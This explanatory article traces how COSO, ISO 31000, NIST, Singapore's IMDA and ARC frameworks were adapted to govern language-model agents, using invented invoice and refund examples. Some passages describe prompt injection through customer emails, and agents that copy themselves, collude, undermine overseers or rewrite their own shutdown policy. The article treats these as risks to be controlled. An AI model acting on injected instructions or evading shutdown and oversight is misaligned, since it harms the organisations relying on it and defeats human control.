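# How enterprise risk management and trust frameworks were adapted to language-model agents

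## What are enterprise risk management, trust frameworks and language-model agents?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the process by which an organisation identifies what could affect its objectives, judges how serious each possibility is, decides how to respond and monitors the result. Companies and public bodies developed it, along with the older discipline of internal control, to govern the work of people and conventional software. Many now also give work to AI agents, which are software systems in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) chooses and carries out actions towards a goal that someone else has set. They mostly govern these agents with existing methods from corporate accounting, banking, computer security, identity management and online platform moderation, each of which was developed in response to a particular problem.

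### COSO and ISO 31000

Most auditors work from texts on internal control and ERM by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US private body created in response to accounting fraud. In 1985 five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives agreed to sponsor a national commission on fraudulent financial reporting. It became known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. The commission was concerned with companies that publish false accounts to enrich themselves, rather than employees who steal from their company. David Landsittel, later COSO's chair, recalled in the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015) that several professional bodies had issued pronouncements on internal control by then, but no single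 source defined effective control. The commission's 1987 report recommended that its sponsors produce one.

The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand did the writing. It expected to take about twelve months but took three years, from August 1989 to September 1992. More than a thousand people contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and field tests. According to Richard Steinberg, who led the project, executives disagreed widely about what internal control meant.

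COSO's *Internal Control* (2013), the current edition, keeps the 1992 definition of internal control: a process through which the board, managers and staff obtain "reasonable assurance" that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty. COSO stresses that the process consists of people and what they do at every level, not just manuals and forms. It has five components: the control environment (the standards of conduct, lines of authority and incentives that leaders set), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals and reconciliations, information and communication, and monitoring. In the 2013 revision, COSO spelled out seventeen principles under these components and widened the reporting objective beyond financial statements.

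COSO's framework had only a modest effect on business in its first decade, although auditing textbooks included it. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting, and auditors to attest to those reports. Landsittel estimated that about 99% of these companies assessed their controls against COSO's framework, although Section 404 does not require its use.

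Controls reduce risk. COSO's 2004 ERM framework also covers risks that an organisation takes deliberately in the hope of gain. Larry Rittenberg, another former chair, told the SEC Historical Society that earlier writing on the subject began with risks, whereas COSO wanted managers to begin with objectives, look across the whole organisation instead of one department at a time, and decide how much risk they were willing to take. The revised edition, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), uses five components and twenty principles to connect ERM more closely to the choice of strategy. It also corrects some common misreadings of the 2004 text, such as the idea that ERM is a department, a checklist or an inventory of risks. Internal control is part of ERM, but COSO publishes the two frameworks separately and neither replaces the other. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision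 confidence* (2026) describes new COSO documents on generative AI, board oversight and practical ERM.

The other common reference is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) replaced the first edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2009), and is a short set of guidelines for any kind of organisation and any kind of risk. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. COSO's internal control framework defines risk more narrowly, as only events that would harm the objectives. The 2018 edition puts more emphasis than the first on leadership by top management and on repeating the process, since new knowledge may require an organisation to revise any earlier step. Because ISO 31000 is guidance, organisations can compare their practices with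 it but cannot be certified. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. The comment period on a committee draft of the third edition had closed by March 2026.

### The risk cycle in one entry

COSO and ISO present the work differently but describe the same cycle: set objectives, identify what could affect them, assess each risk, treat it, monitor the result, report, and begin again. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book", gives a detailed public account of this cycle. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, issues it for federal agencies and keeps it consistent with COSO's framework.

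Organisations record the results in a risk register, a table with one entry for each risk. The entry below concerns a clerk who pays suppliers' invoices. The company and its figures are imaginary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Pay every genuine invoice once, in the right amount, within 30 days |
| Risk | The clerk pays a forged invoice, or a real one on which a fraudster has changed the bank account |
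| Inherent risk | 12 wrong payments a year at $10,000 each: $120,000 |
| Control | A second employee phones the supplier about any new bank account and approves the payment; each month the company compares payments with suppliers' statements |
| Residual risk | 2 wrong payments a year at $10,000 each: $20,000 |
| Risk appetite | Payment losses of up to $30,000 a year |
| Key risk indicator | Changes of bank account with no record of a phone call; three in one month suspend all further changes |
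| Owner | Head of accounts payable |

The objective comes first because a risk is always a risk to an objective. GAO says managers should define objectives in specific and measurable terms and set a risk tolerance for each, meaning the variation in performance they will accept. An agency that aims to process benefit applications within 10 business days might tolerate 8 to 12. Risk appetite is a broader term for the amount and kind of risk that an organisation says it will accept in pursuit of its objectives. Boards usually set the appetite, and managers translate it into tolerances for particular activities.

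Managers then assess the risk they have identified by estimating how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. They also consider its nature, because fraud calls for different treatment from an honest mistake. Inherent risk is the risk before management acts, in this case with a clerk working alone and nobody checking. Residual risk is what remains once the response is in place. Managers estimate both, and subtracting the residual estimate from the inherent one gives the benefit the company expects from its controls, here $100,000 a year.

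Under GAO's scheme, managers can treat a risk in one of four ways. They can accept it and do nothing, avoid it by stopping the activity, reduce its likelihood or size, or share it with someone else, such as an insurer. The company in the example chose to reduce its risk with two kinds of control. The phone call and second approval are a preventive control, which acts before the money leaves. The monthly comparison is a detective control, which finds a wrong payment afterwards so that the company can try to recover it. GAO tells agencies to consider preventive controls first because they are generally cheaper and are effective against fraud. ISO cautions in its definition of a control that the measure may not always have the effect its designers intended or assumed.

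The residual risk of $20,000 is below the company's appetite of $30,000, so it needs no further controls. If the residual risk had exceeded the appetite, managers would have had to strengthen the controls or reconsider how much loss was tolerable. The company must still watch for signs that its estimate is wrong. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measure that shows when a risk is growing and triggers a set response at a threshold. Here the KRI is the number of skipped phone calls, which the company can see immediately, whereas the resulting losses may take months to surface. The head of accounts payable reports the KRI and any losses upwards, and the next assessment starts from those numbers.

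### Separation of duties and the three lines

Using a second employee, as in the register entry, is an example of separation of duties, which auditors also call segregation of duties. It means splitting a task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve it. GAO lists the duties to separate as authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods involved. A clerk who can enter an invoice but cannot release the payment needs an accomplice to steal. This lowers the risk of fraud but doesn't remove it, because two employees can collude. An office too small to split the work needs some other check.

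The three lines model extends the same thinking from a single task to the whole organisation. It was developed by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, which used to call it the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who deliver the organisation's products and services and manage the risks of that work, including the clerk and the head of accounts payable. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance, security and risk. They advise, monitor and challenge the first line, but they are part of management and so never fully independent of it. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board. To protect its independence, it makes no management decisions and gives no assurance on activities it was recently responsible for. In the invoice example, a compliance officer might set the rule about phone calls, and an internal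 auditor might later check fifty payments for a record of each call.

The lines in the Three Lines Model are roles that operate at the same time, and one team or even one person can hold more than one of them. The IIA published a revised statement of the model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the revision keeps the core structure and gives more detail on accountability, independence and coordination. According to IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* (2026), the new text primarily addresses boards.

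### Three meanings of "trust framework"

Organisations that look beyond accounting for ways to govern agents soon meet the phrase "trust framework", which has at least three unrelated meanings.

In corporate technology departments, "trust framework" tends to mean trust, risk and security management (TRiSM), the research firm Gartner's name for a set of control categories for AI. Gartner meant it for companies that run AI models and applications in their own business and want to keep them reliable, secure and within policy.

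Specialists in digital identity use "trust framework" to mean the rules under which one organisation accepts another's confirmation of who someone is. A bank that lets customers sign in with an identity verified by another firm needs to know how that firm checked the person, how it protects the login, and who bears the loss if it made a mistake. Further rules determine which systems and records the holder of the identity may open. All these rules are meant to control entry to systems. They first applied to people, and later also to the devices and programs that connect on their behalf.

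On online platforms, "trust and safety" means writing rules for users, detecting violations, enforcing the rules and hearing appeals. Platforms set up these programmes to govern conduct among large numbers of strangers, including spam, harassment and scams.

An online marketplace could need all of them: TRiSM for the model that ranks its listings, identity rules for a seller who logs in to change a bank account, and trust and safety for a buyer's complaint that the goods were fake.

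### What an agent is made of

An agent has five parts. The central part is the model, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The instructions are text that the developer and the deploying organisation write in advance to set out the goal and the rules. Tools are functions, such as "search the mailbox" or "make a payment", that ordinary software runs when the model requests them. The model outputs each request in a fixed format and receives the result as more text. Memory is what carries over from one step to the next, mainly the running record of the task, plus any notes the system keeps between tasks. Permissions are the accounts, passwords and limits that determine which of the model's requests succeed.

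Accounting departments used automation before language models existed, and many run software robots that execute steps a programmer has fixed in advance. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, a guide for COSO, Emett et al. (2026) contrast the static logic of these robots with the probabilistic output of generative AI. One of their examples is an agent that pulls ledger data, runs the reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks and compiles the answers for a reviewer.

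Suppose the imaginary company gives the clerk's invoices to such an agent. The company tells it to check each invoice against the purchase order and delivery record, pay amounts up to $5,000 that the documents support, and pass everything else to the head of accounts payable. One run might go as follows.

1. An email arrives with an invoice for $4,800 for office chairs. The software starts a run and gives the model the instructions and the email.
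2. The model requests the purchase order. The ordering system returns one for $4,500.
3. The model requests a search of the mailbox for messages from the supplier. One of them shows that the company's buyer agreed to a delivery charge of $300.
4. The model requests the delivery record, which shows that all the chairs arrived, and then the supplier's file, where the bank account is the same as the one on the invoice.
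5. The model requests a payment of $4,800. The payment system confirms that the agent's account may pay up to $5,000, and sends the money.
6. The model adds a note about the delivery charge to the log, and the run ends.

The model chose the third step itself. Its instructions did not mention the mailbox or delivery charges; it selected the search from its available tools in response to the $300 gap. In another run on the same invoice, it might check the delivery record first or pass the discrepancy to a person. But the permissions are ordinary software and stay the same from run to run, so a request to pay $5,001 would fail whatever text the model produced.

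### Assumptions that the older methods share

Accountants, bankers, security engineers and platform moderators worked out their methods separately, with people and conventional software in mind. Four assumptions recur across them.

Enterprise risk management and trust frameworks assume that an accountable person is behind every action. One of COSO's seventeen principles is that the organisation holds individuals accountable for their part in internal control, which GAO says is done through performance appraisals and disciplinary action. When a contractor does the work, management remains responsible for the controls over it. Each entry in a risk register has an owner, each login belongs to somebody, and platform operators who suspend an account expect its holder to notice and perhaps appeal.

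Audits and model validation assume that the system under control behaves consistently. An auditor who examines fifty of a year's payments can draw a sound conclusion about the thousands of others if the clerk and the software handled them in much the same way. A bank that validates a credit model before use relies on it to keep computing as it did in the tests. GAO regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because human error affects them less, and it considers a control more precise when people or machines perform it routinely and consistently.

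Enterprise risk management depends on somebody being able to list the risks, because a person must think of an event and write it down before assigning it a likelihood, an estimate of damage, a control and an owner. GAO suggests looking for possible risks in past control failures, audit findings, forecasts, data analysis, and conversations with suppliers and other outside parties. A platform's rules likewise name the kinds of conduct its moderators should look for, and access rules name the resources that need protection.

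Changes arrive on a schedule, or at least with enough notice for someone to assess them first. Risk assessments take place at regular intervals, "such as annually" in GAO's wording, and when something significant happens. GAO recognises that significant changes can come "quickly and unexpectedly", so it requires agencies to prepare a procedure for assessing them in advance. Even then, managers assess the change and revise the controls where necessary before they start the new programme or alter the old one.

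## How was the general risk-management cycle extended to AI and then to agents?

The first general guides to AI risk kept the cycle of objectives, assessment, treatment and monitoring, and mostly added to it. They listed new causes of failure, such as biased training data, and new people to consider, because a faulty model can harm someone who has no dealings with the organisation that runs it. These guides appeared in 2023 and 2024, when most organisations used language models to produce text for a person to read. Later guides covered systems that act, and some began the assessment with what a system can do.

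### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000 and adapted that standard's definition of risk to mean the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies, assigning responsibility and deciding how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measuring means testing the system and tracking the risks identified during mapping. Managing means ranking those risks, responding to them and monitoring them. Governing continues throughout, and organisations repeat the other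 three functions as the system changes.

The head of accounts payable in the invoice example would recognise much of this. NIST's four responses to a risk match GAO's. NIST also asks organisations to document residual risk and, in keeping with the three lines model, to involve assessors who did not build the system.

NIST's additions to the general cycle mostly concern harm to outsiders and the measurement of risk. COSO considers risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment. NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, security, privacy and fairness, and warns that they can conflict. It acknowledges that reliable ways to measure risk may not exist, that laboratory results may not hold in use, and that a company buying a model may be unable to see how the developer assessed it. NIST does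 not prescribe a risk tolerance.

A NIST profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists twelve risks that generative models create or worsen, including confabulation (false statements presented with confidence), leaks of personal data and help with weapons. It ties more than 200 suggested actions to the four functions. The profile comes closest to covering agents in its discussion of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later retrieve. Most of the twelve categories concern what a model produces and how people use it, so a team worried about an agent making a wrongful payment would have to put that risk under information security or under the category for how people and AI systems work together.

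### Two international standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February, is a guidance document. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds remarks on AI to parts of the general text. Its annexes list objectives such as fairness and robustness, describe sources of risk such as the level of automation, and match the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life.

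ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements against which an organisation can be certified. It is a management-system standard, which means it specifies how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, audits itself and corrects its faults. It follows the same sequence of clauses as ISO's standards for quality and information security. It also adopts two features of the security standard: an annex of controls (38 in this case) and a statement in which the organisation lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. The main new requirement is an assessment of how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. A certificate covers the management system and does not establish that any particular AI system is safe.

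The two ISO standards and NIST's framework define AI broadly enough to include agents, but none of them specifies which tools a company should give an agent or at which step the agent should stop and ask a person. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) makes a similar criticism of NIST's framework, arguing that it offers clear principles but does not examine specific technical measures.

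### From OpenAI's practices to the work at Berkeley and NIST

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2023, was an early attempt to fill the gap. It proposed seven practices: check that the agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for important ones, give it cautious defaults, make its activity understandable to users, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to somebody, and keep the ability to shut it down. It divided responsibility among the model's developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the user. The paper predates most commercial agents and poses many open questions. Khoo and colleagues place it among works too narrow or too general for organisations to apply, but nearly all seven practices recur in the later frameworks.

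Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, extended NIST's framework more directly. Their Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had already written *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026 it added a profile for agents, which argues that model-centred methods cannot adequately address systems that make independent decisions, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The new profile covers dangers absent from an ordinary risk register, such as agents that copy themselves, collude or undermine the people overseeing them.

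Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but argues that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". If an agent can rewrite the policy that governs its shutdown, the shutdown control gives no protection. The objection is strongest against controls that depend on the agent's cooperation. It is weaker against a payment limit enforced by a separate system that the agent cannot change.

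NIST began its own programme on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols through which agents connect to other systems, and research on agent security and identity. The agency asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, and planned listening sessions, starting in April, about barriers to adoption in particular sectors. The programme's stated aims emphasise adoption and US leadership as much as risk.

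NIST's later work on agents consists mostly of separate pieces that an organisation would have to assemble. It includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST produced with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. (US government documents have used "super intelligence" in place of "AI" since the second half of 2026.) In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December, but did not describe it as a product of the Initiative.

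NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces an October draft that deals directly with ERM. The draft is a new edition of the agency's guide to bringing technology risks into the enterprise's overall portfolio, and the list of those risks now includes "super intelligence" beside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. NIST wants organisations to express these risks in terms of money, mission and reputation so that executives can compare them with non-technical ones.

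### Singapore's framework

Singapore wrote a separate framework for agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version, 1.5, of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It guides any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

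IMDA arranges its advice in four dimensions:

1. Assess the risks and bound them before deployment.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing duties among executives, product teams, security staff, users and suppliers, and by deciding where a person must approve.
3. Apply technical controls: test the whole workflow, release the agent gradually and monitor it in use.
4. Enable users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and whom to contact, and by keeping staff able to do the work themselves.

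The first dimension still assesses risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, but IMDA names factors for each that suit agents. Impact depends on the field of use, data sensitivity, access to outside systems, whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether its actions can be reversed. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task, exposure to untrusted material, reliance on an outside supplier, and the number of interacting agents.

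IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the extent to which it decides its own steps. For example, a software agent may be able to choose how to investigate a fault but unable to change any files.

An organisation can limit either property. It can withhold tools and data the task does not need, or make the agent follow a fixed procedure. It can also run the agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage from a failure. IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software to instructions, which the model may disregard. For example, if an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent permissions they do not hold themselves.

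Some permitted actions still require the agent to stop at a checkpoint and wait for a person's approval. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own, such as approval for any purchase above a certain sum. The request should be short and make the risk clear, and the system should refuse the action if nobody is available to answer. IMDA also recommends auditing the approvals, because people tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right, which is known as automation bias.

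The framework includes case studies that companies contributed. Dayos, a business software firm based in Singapore, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
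|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer samples the records every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes of permissions | Nothing |

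Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no figure for wrong resolutions, so the case shows how a company can draw the boundaries but not how well they work. Access requests fall in the first tier, as fully reversible, while changes of permissions fall in the third. That boundary looks doubtful, because an administrator can revoke access that the agent should not have granted but cannot undo the disclosure of a document someone has already read. Asking the requester to confirm the agent's proposal also does not protect against an impostor, who would confirm it.

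IMDA addresses unscheduled change by listing triggers for a fresh review, including a new model or tool, a shift in the business, odd behaviour and new regulation. A minor change, such as refined wording in the agent's instructions, may get a lighter review than a new model. This seems practical, but IMDA also warns that small changes can cascade into large effects, and an organisation may not know beforehand which ones will.

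### From capabilities to controls

IMDA refers readers who want a fuller list of controls to the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Its authors include Shaun Khoo and Jessica Foo of GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services. The framework is written for a central governance team that must deal with many agents and cannot commission a separate study of each one. The team ends up with a risk register, which it fills in using a new method.

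An imaginary online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, decides whether the retailer's policy allows a refund, pays any refund that is due and replies. The policy allows refunds on goods returned within 30 days. The scores below are also imaginary.

The team begins by describing the agent's components, design and capabilities. Its components are the model, the instructions (here, the refund policy), the tools and the memory. Its design covers how several agents connect, who has access to what, and what the system logs. Its capabilities are the actions it can take without help. Khoo and colleagues list thirteen of these, grouped into thinking, dealing with people and other systems, and operating on data and machines. The refund agent has at least three that matter. It reads the mailbox and the order records (file and data management),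 pays refunds (business transactions), and writes to customers in the retailer's name (official communication).

This classification takes judgment. A team could reasonably file the mailbox under "other programmatic interfaces", since the agent reaches it through a software connection. The draft register lists only one risk for that capability, incorrect use of an unfamiliar interface. Under file and data management, the team would also see prompt injection through malicious data, which is probably the largest danger for this agent. The general risks listed for every agent's components would cover part of the gap, but a team in a hurry could still miss the danger.

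Next, the team writes down risks. Each must start from a component, a design feature or a capability, occur through one of three failure modes, and end in at least one of nine hazards. The agent itself can fail, an outsider can manipulate it, or a tool or resource can malfunction. Four hazards concern security, such as exposed data, and five concern safety, such as criminal activity or the spread of false information. None of the nine is losing money through an honest mistake, so the retailer would have to interpret one of them broadly to cover a refund paid in error. The draft register makes this easier because its entry for unauthorised transactions mentions financial loss.

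The team then scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each score. In the paper's worked examples, the team drops any risk that scores below either minimum. The retailer sets both minimums at three.

| Source | Failure mode | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and data management | Outside manipulation | A customer hides instructions in an email, and the agent refunds an order that does not qualify | 4 | 5 | Yes |
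| Business transactions | Agent failure | The agent misreads the policy and refunds goods that came back too late | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Official communication | Agent failure | The agent promises a customer money that the policy does not allow | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Business transactions | Outside manipulation | A thief obtains the agent's payment credentials and pays out large sums | 5 | 2 | No |
| Tools | Tool malfunction | The order system loses the record of a refund, and the agent pays it again | 2 | 3 | No |

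The fourth row shows a weakness in the screen. The retailer drops credential theft because it is unlikely, even though it would do more damage than any other risk in the table. A single score, calculated by multiplying likelihood by damage, would have ranked it above the false promise in the third row.

Screening reduces the work considerably. Khoo and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. Of 38 applicable risks, 10 remain after screening, and those lead to 17 controls. An imaginary coding agent starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because its owner has set a lower threshold. But some of the research assistant's scores already take safeguards into account. Khoo and colleagues rate an untrustworthy model as very unlikely because the assistant uses a trusted supplier, so the risk drops out, even though using a trusted supplier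 is the control they recommend for it. Unless the team records inherent and residual risk separately, as in the invoice example, a developer could later change suppliers without knowing that the assessment relied on the old one.

The team then looks up controls for the risks that remain. The framework grades these as fundamental requirements, standard measures that developers should adopt or adapt, and best practice for high-risk systems. Against prompt injection, the draft register suggests refusing outside files unless someone has scanned them, marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data, and using a second model to extract only the necessary fields. The retailer cannot refuse outside material, because the job consists of handling customers' emails, but it can use the second model to pass on only the order number and the reason for the return.

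One suggested control for transactions is to require the user's explicit confirmation. This protects a shopper whose agent is spending the shopper's money, but not the retailer, because the retailer's "user" is the customer asking for the refund. Another control from the same list suits the retailer better. It allows the agent only to propose a transaction, which a separate controller then carries out. The retailer could program the controller to check that the order exists and has not already been refunded, that the refund does not exceed the price paid, and that the money goes back to the original card.

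The last step is to judge the residual risk. With the controller in place, a customer who manipulates the agent can recover at most the price of the order. If the controller also checks that the goods were returned in time, the risk is limited to cases where the retailer waives the return, such as a vase that arrived broken, for which the agent may have only the customer's word. Khoo and colleagues warn that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that capabilities can create risks in combination. The refund agent has the second problem. Reading strangers' emails does limited harm by itself, as does paying refunds on instructions from staff, but the combination is dangerous, and a register organised by single capabilities has no obvious place to record it.

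### What starting from capabilities gains, and what remains to judge

A use case is a poor guide to what an agent can do, since "customer service" could mean reciting opening hours or paying refunds. If the retailer started with an agent that recites opening hours and later gave it a payment tool, a list of use cases would stay the same, but a list of capabilities would gain an entry, with its risks and controls. Khoo and colleagues point out different problems with listing tools: several products may do the same thing, one connection may allow many different actions, and the products change quickly. According to IMDA, GovTech gave its staff two coding assistants in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. A register of capabilities would need new entries for the third only if it could do something the first two could not.

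GovTech Singapore's *Why ARC* also argues for tying risks to capabilities instead of trying to list every risk. A developer who declares a capability receives a ready-made set of risks, which eases the old requirement that somebody think of each event beforehand. Somebody still had to compile the set, and *Why ARC* advises keeping only risks supported by research or real cases, which favours failures that have already happened. According to the paper, the framework has had no empirical evaluation. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) also begins by profiling an agent's capabilities, and it relies on an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, to identify the risks that come with them.

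The team considers the use case again when it scores impact, since an invented fact matters more in a legal filing than in an advertisement. None of these documents supplies the scores or sets a limit for residual risk. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Elsewhere, it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount, which each organisation must choose. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* allows 6 to 12 months for an organisation to adapt the capabilities, risks and controls to its own industry, technology and risk appetite. Small choices can change the results. If the retailer had set its minimum for likelihood at four, as the owner of the research assistant did, the agent's false promises to customers would also have dropped off the list.

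## How do auditors and bank supervisors treat an agent?

Singapore's guidance and the ARC framework leave each organisation to score its own risks and set its own limits. Auditors and bank supervisors then have to judge whether the resulting controls work. In early 2026, the two professions took different approaches to generative AI. In February, COSO extended its internal control framework to generative AI, including agents. In April, the three US federal banking agencies rewrote their guidance on quantitative models but excluded generative AI and agents.

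Auditors and bank supervisors treat agents differently partly because they work to different schedules. The auditor of a large listed US company must give an opinion on its financial controls every year. If an agent posts entries to the company's ledger during the year, the auditor needs a way to test the agent's work that same year. A supervisor can use its general powers to examine a bank while putting off guidance on a particular technology.

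### From software robots to agents

COSO's guide, by Emett and colleagues, keeps all five components and seventeen principles of the 2013 framework. It argues that generative AI does not change this foundation, because the components describe what an organisation needs to meet its objectives without prescribing any technology.

COSO had taken a similar approach in an earlier guide to robotic process automation, the use of rule-based software robots for tasks such as copying an invoice number from an email into the ledger. That guide fitted the robots into COSO's existing framework, and Emett and colleagues present their guide as its successor.

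A company needs many of the same controls for an agent as for a robot, including a named owner, restricted access and approval before anyone changes the settings. For generative AI, the settings include the model's instructions, the documents it can search, the model version and the thresholds at which it acts. Emett and colleagues want companies to record every version of these settings and to be able to restore an earlier one.

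The guides differ on how far to trust the output. Because a generative model can produce errors that sound confident, Emett and colleagues tell companies to treat its output as a claim that needs evidence. They also ask companies to consider first whether a robot or an older kind of machine learning would do the job more reliably. In the invoice example, a fixed rule could pay every invoice that exactly matches the purchase order and the delivery record, and the agent would handle only the discrepancies.

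Like the ARC framework, the guide classifies systems by what they do. It has eight capability types:

1. extracting data from documents and other sources
2. cleaning and combining data
3. processing and reconciling transactions
4. coordinating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously
5. producing forecasts, judgments and draft analyses
6. monitoring activity for anomalies
7. retrieving and summarising information
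8. working with people through a chat interface

Agents appear by name in the fourth type, but most real agents would belong to several types. The invoice agent extracts data from emails, processes transactions, chooses its own steps and judges whether a delivery charge explains a $300 gap, so its owner would have to combine at least four sets of controls.

### What COSO asks of an autonomous workflow

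An appendix to the guide profiles each capability type, listing its risks, controls under each of COSO's five components, and suggested measurements. The table below summarises the controls for agents that coordinate and perform tasks. The right-hand column applies them to the imaginary company.

| COSO component | Controls in the profile | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Name a steward for the workflow; define who must approve changes to it | The head of accounts payable approves any new type of payment |
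| Risk assessment | Test how the agent routes unusual cases; look for breaches of separation of duties | Submit an invoice from a firm owned by the employee who would approve it |
| Control activities | Simulate changes first; require several people to approve them; show the reason for each routing decision | Replay last month's invoices before raising the $5,000 limit |
| Information and communication | Notify the people affected by a change; give them a way to dispute a decision | Tell buyers which discrepancies the agent will now send to them |
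| Monitoring | Audit the outcomes; analyse how often people override the agent or it passes work to them | Investigate if staff begin to reverse more of its decisions |

These controls mainly concern routing, meaning which person or system receives each piece of work. In the profile's example, a system sends audit papers to a junior employee because someone mislabelled that employee's expertise, and the steward adds a second check for high-risk papers. An agent that can pay suppliers could do more damage, but the profile does not mention limits on an agent's tools or permissions, or the danger of prompt injection. Emett and colleagues discuss excessive powers and insecure connections under fraud risk, and list prompt injection in the profile for chat assistants, so a company that used only the agent profile as its checklist would miss these risks.

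### When a company relies on the output

How much evidence a company must keep depends on whether it relies on the AI. For the controls over financial reporting that Section 404 covers, Emett and colleagues define a company as relying on an AI system when its managers use the system's output as part of their evidence that a control is well designed or works.

When an AI system matches ledger entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the postings after looking only at the system's output, the company is relying on the AI. The company should record the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for an auditor to assess the control. It may keep less documentation if the system only suggests matches and an employee repeats the matching independently, because the company is then not relying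 on the AI.

Emett and colleagues also count it as non-reliance when the employee repeats the matching for only a sample of the items, which makes the boundary between reliance and non-reliance less clear. A company that rechecks 60 matches out of several thousand still depends on the AI for all the others. The sample can justify that dependence if it is large enough to reveal the errors that matter.

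### Ten thousand items a month

The guide's example of an agent that reconciles accounts shows how large a sample might need to be. The agent posts a match to the ledger automatically when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. It queues everything else for a person to review. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company samples the postings after each change.

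Emett and colleagues give no volumes or error rates, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 items arrive each month. The agent posts 9,200 automatically and sends 800 to the queue. If 0.3% of the automatic postings are wrong, about 28 errors enter the ledger each month (9,200 × 0.003 = 27.6).

The people reviewing the queue will see none of these errors, because the queue contains only the items the agent was unsure about, and all 28 wrong postings scored above the threshold. Somebody has to check the automatic postings separately.

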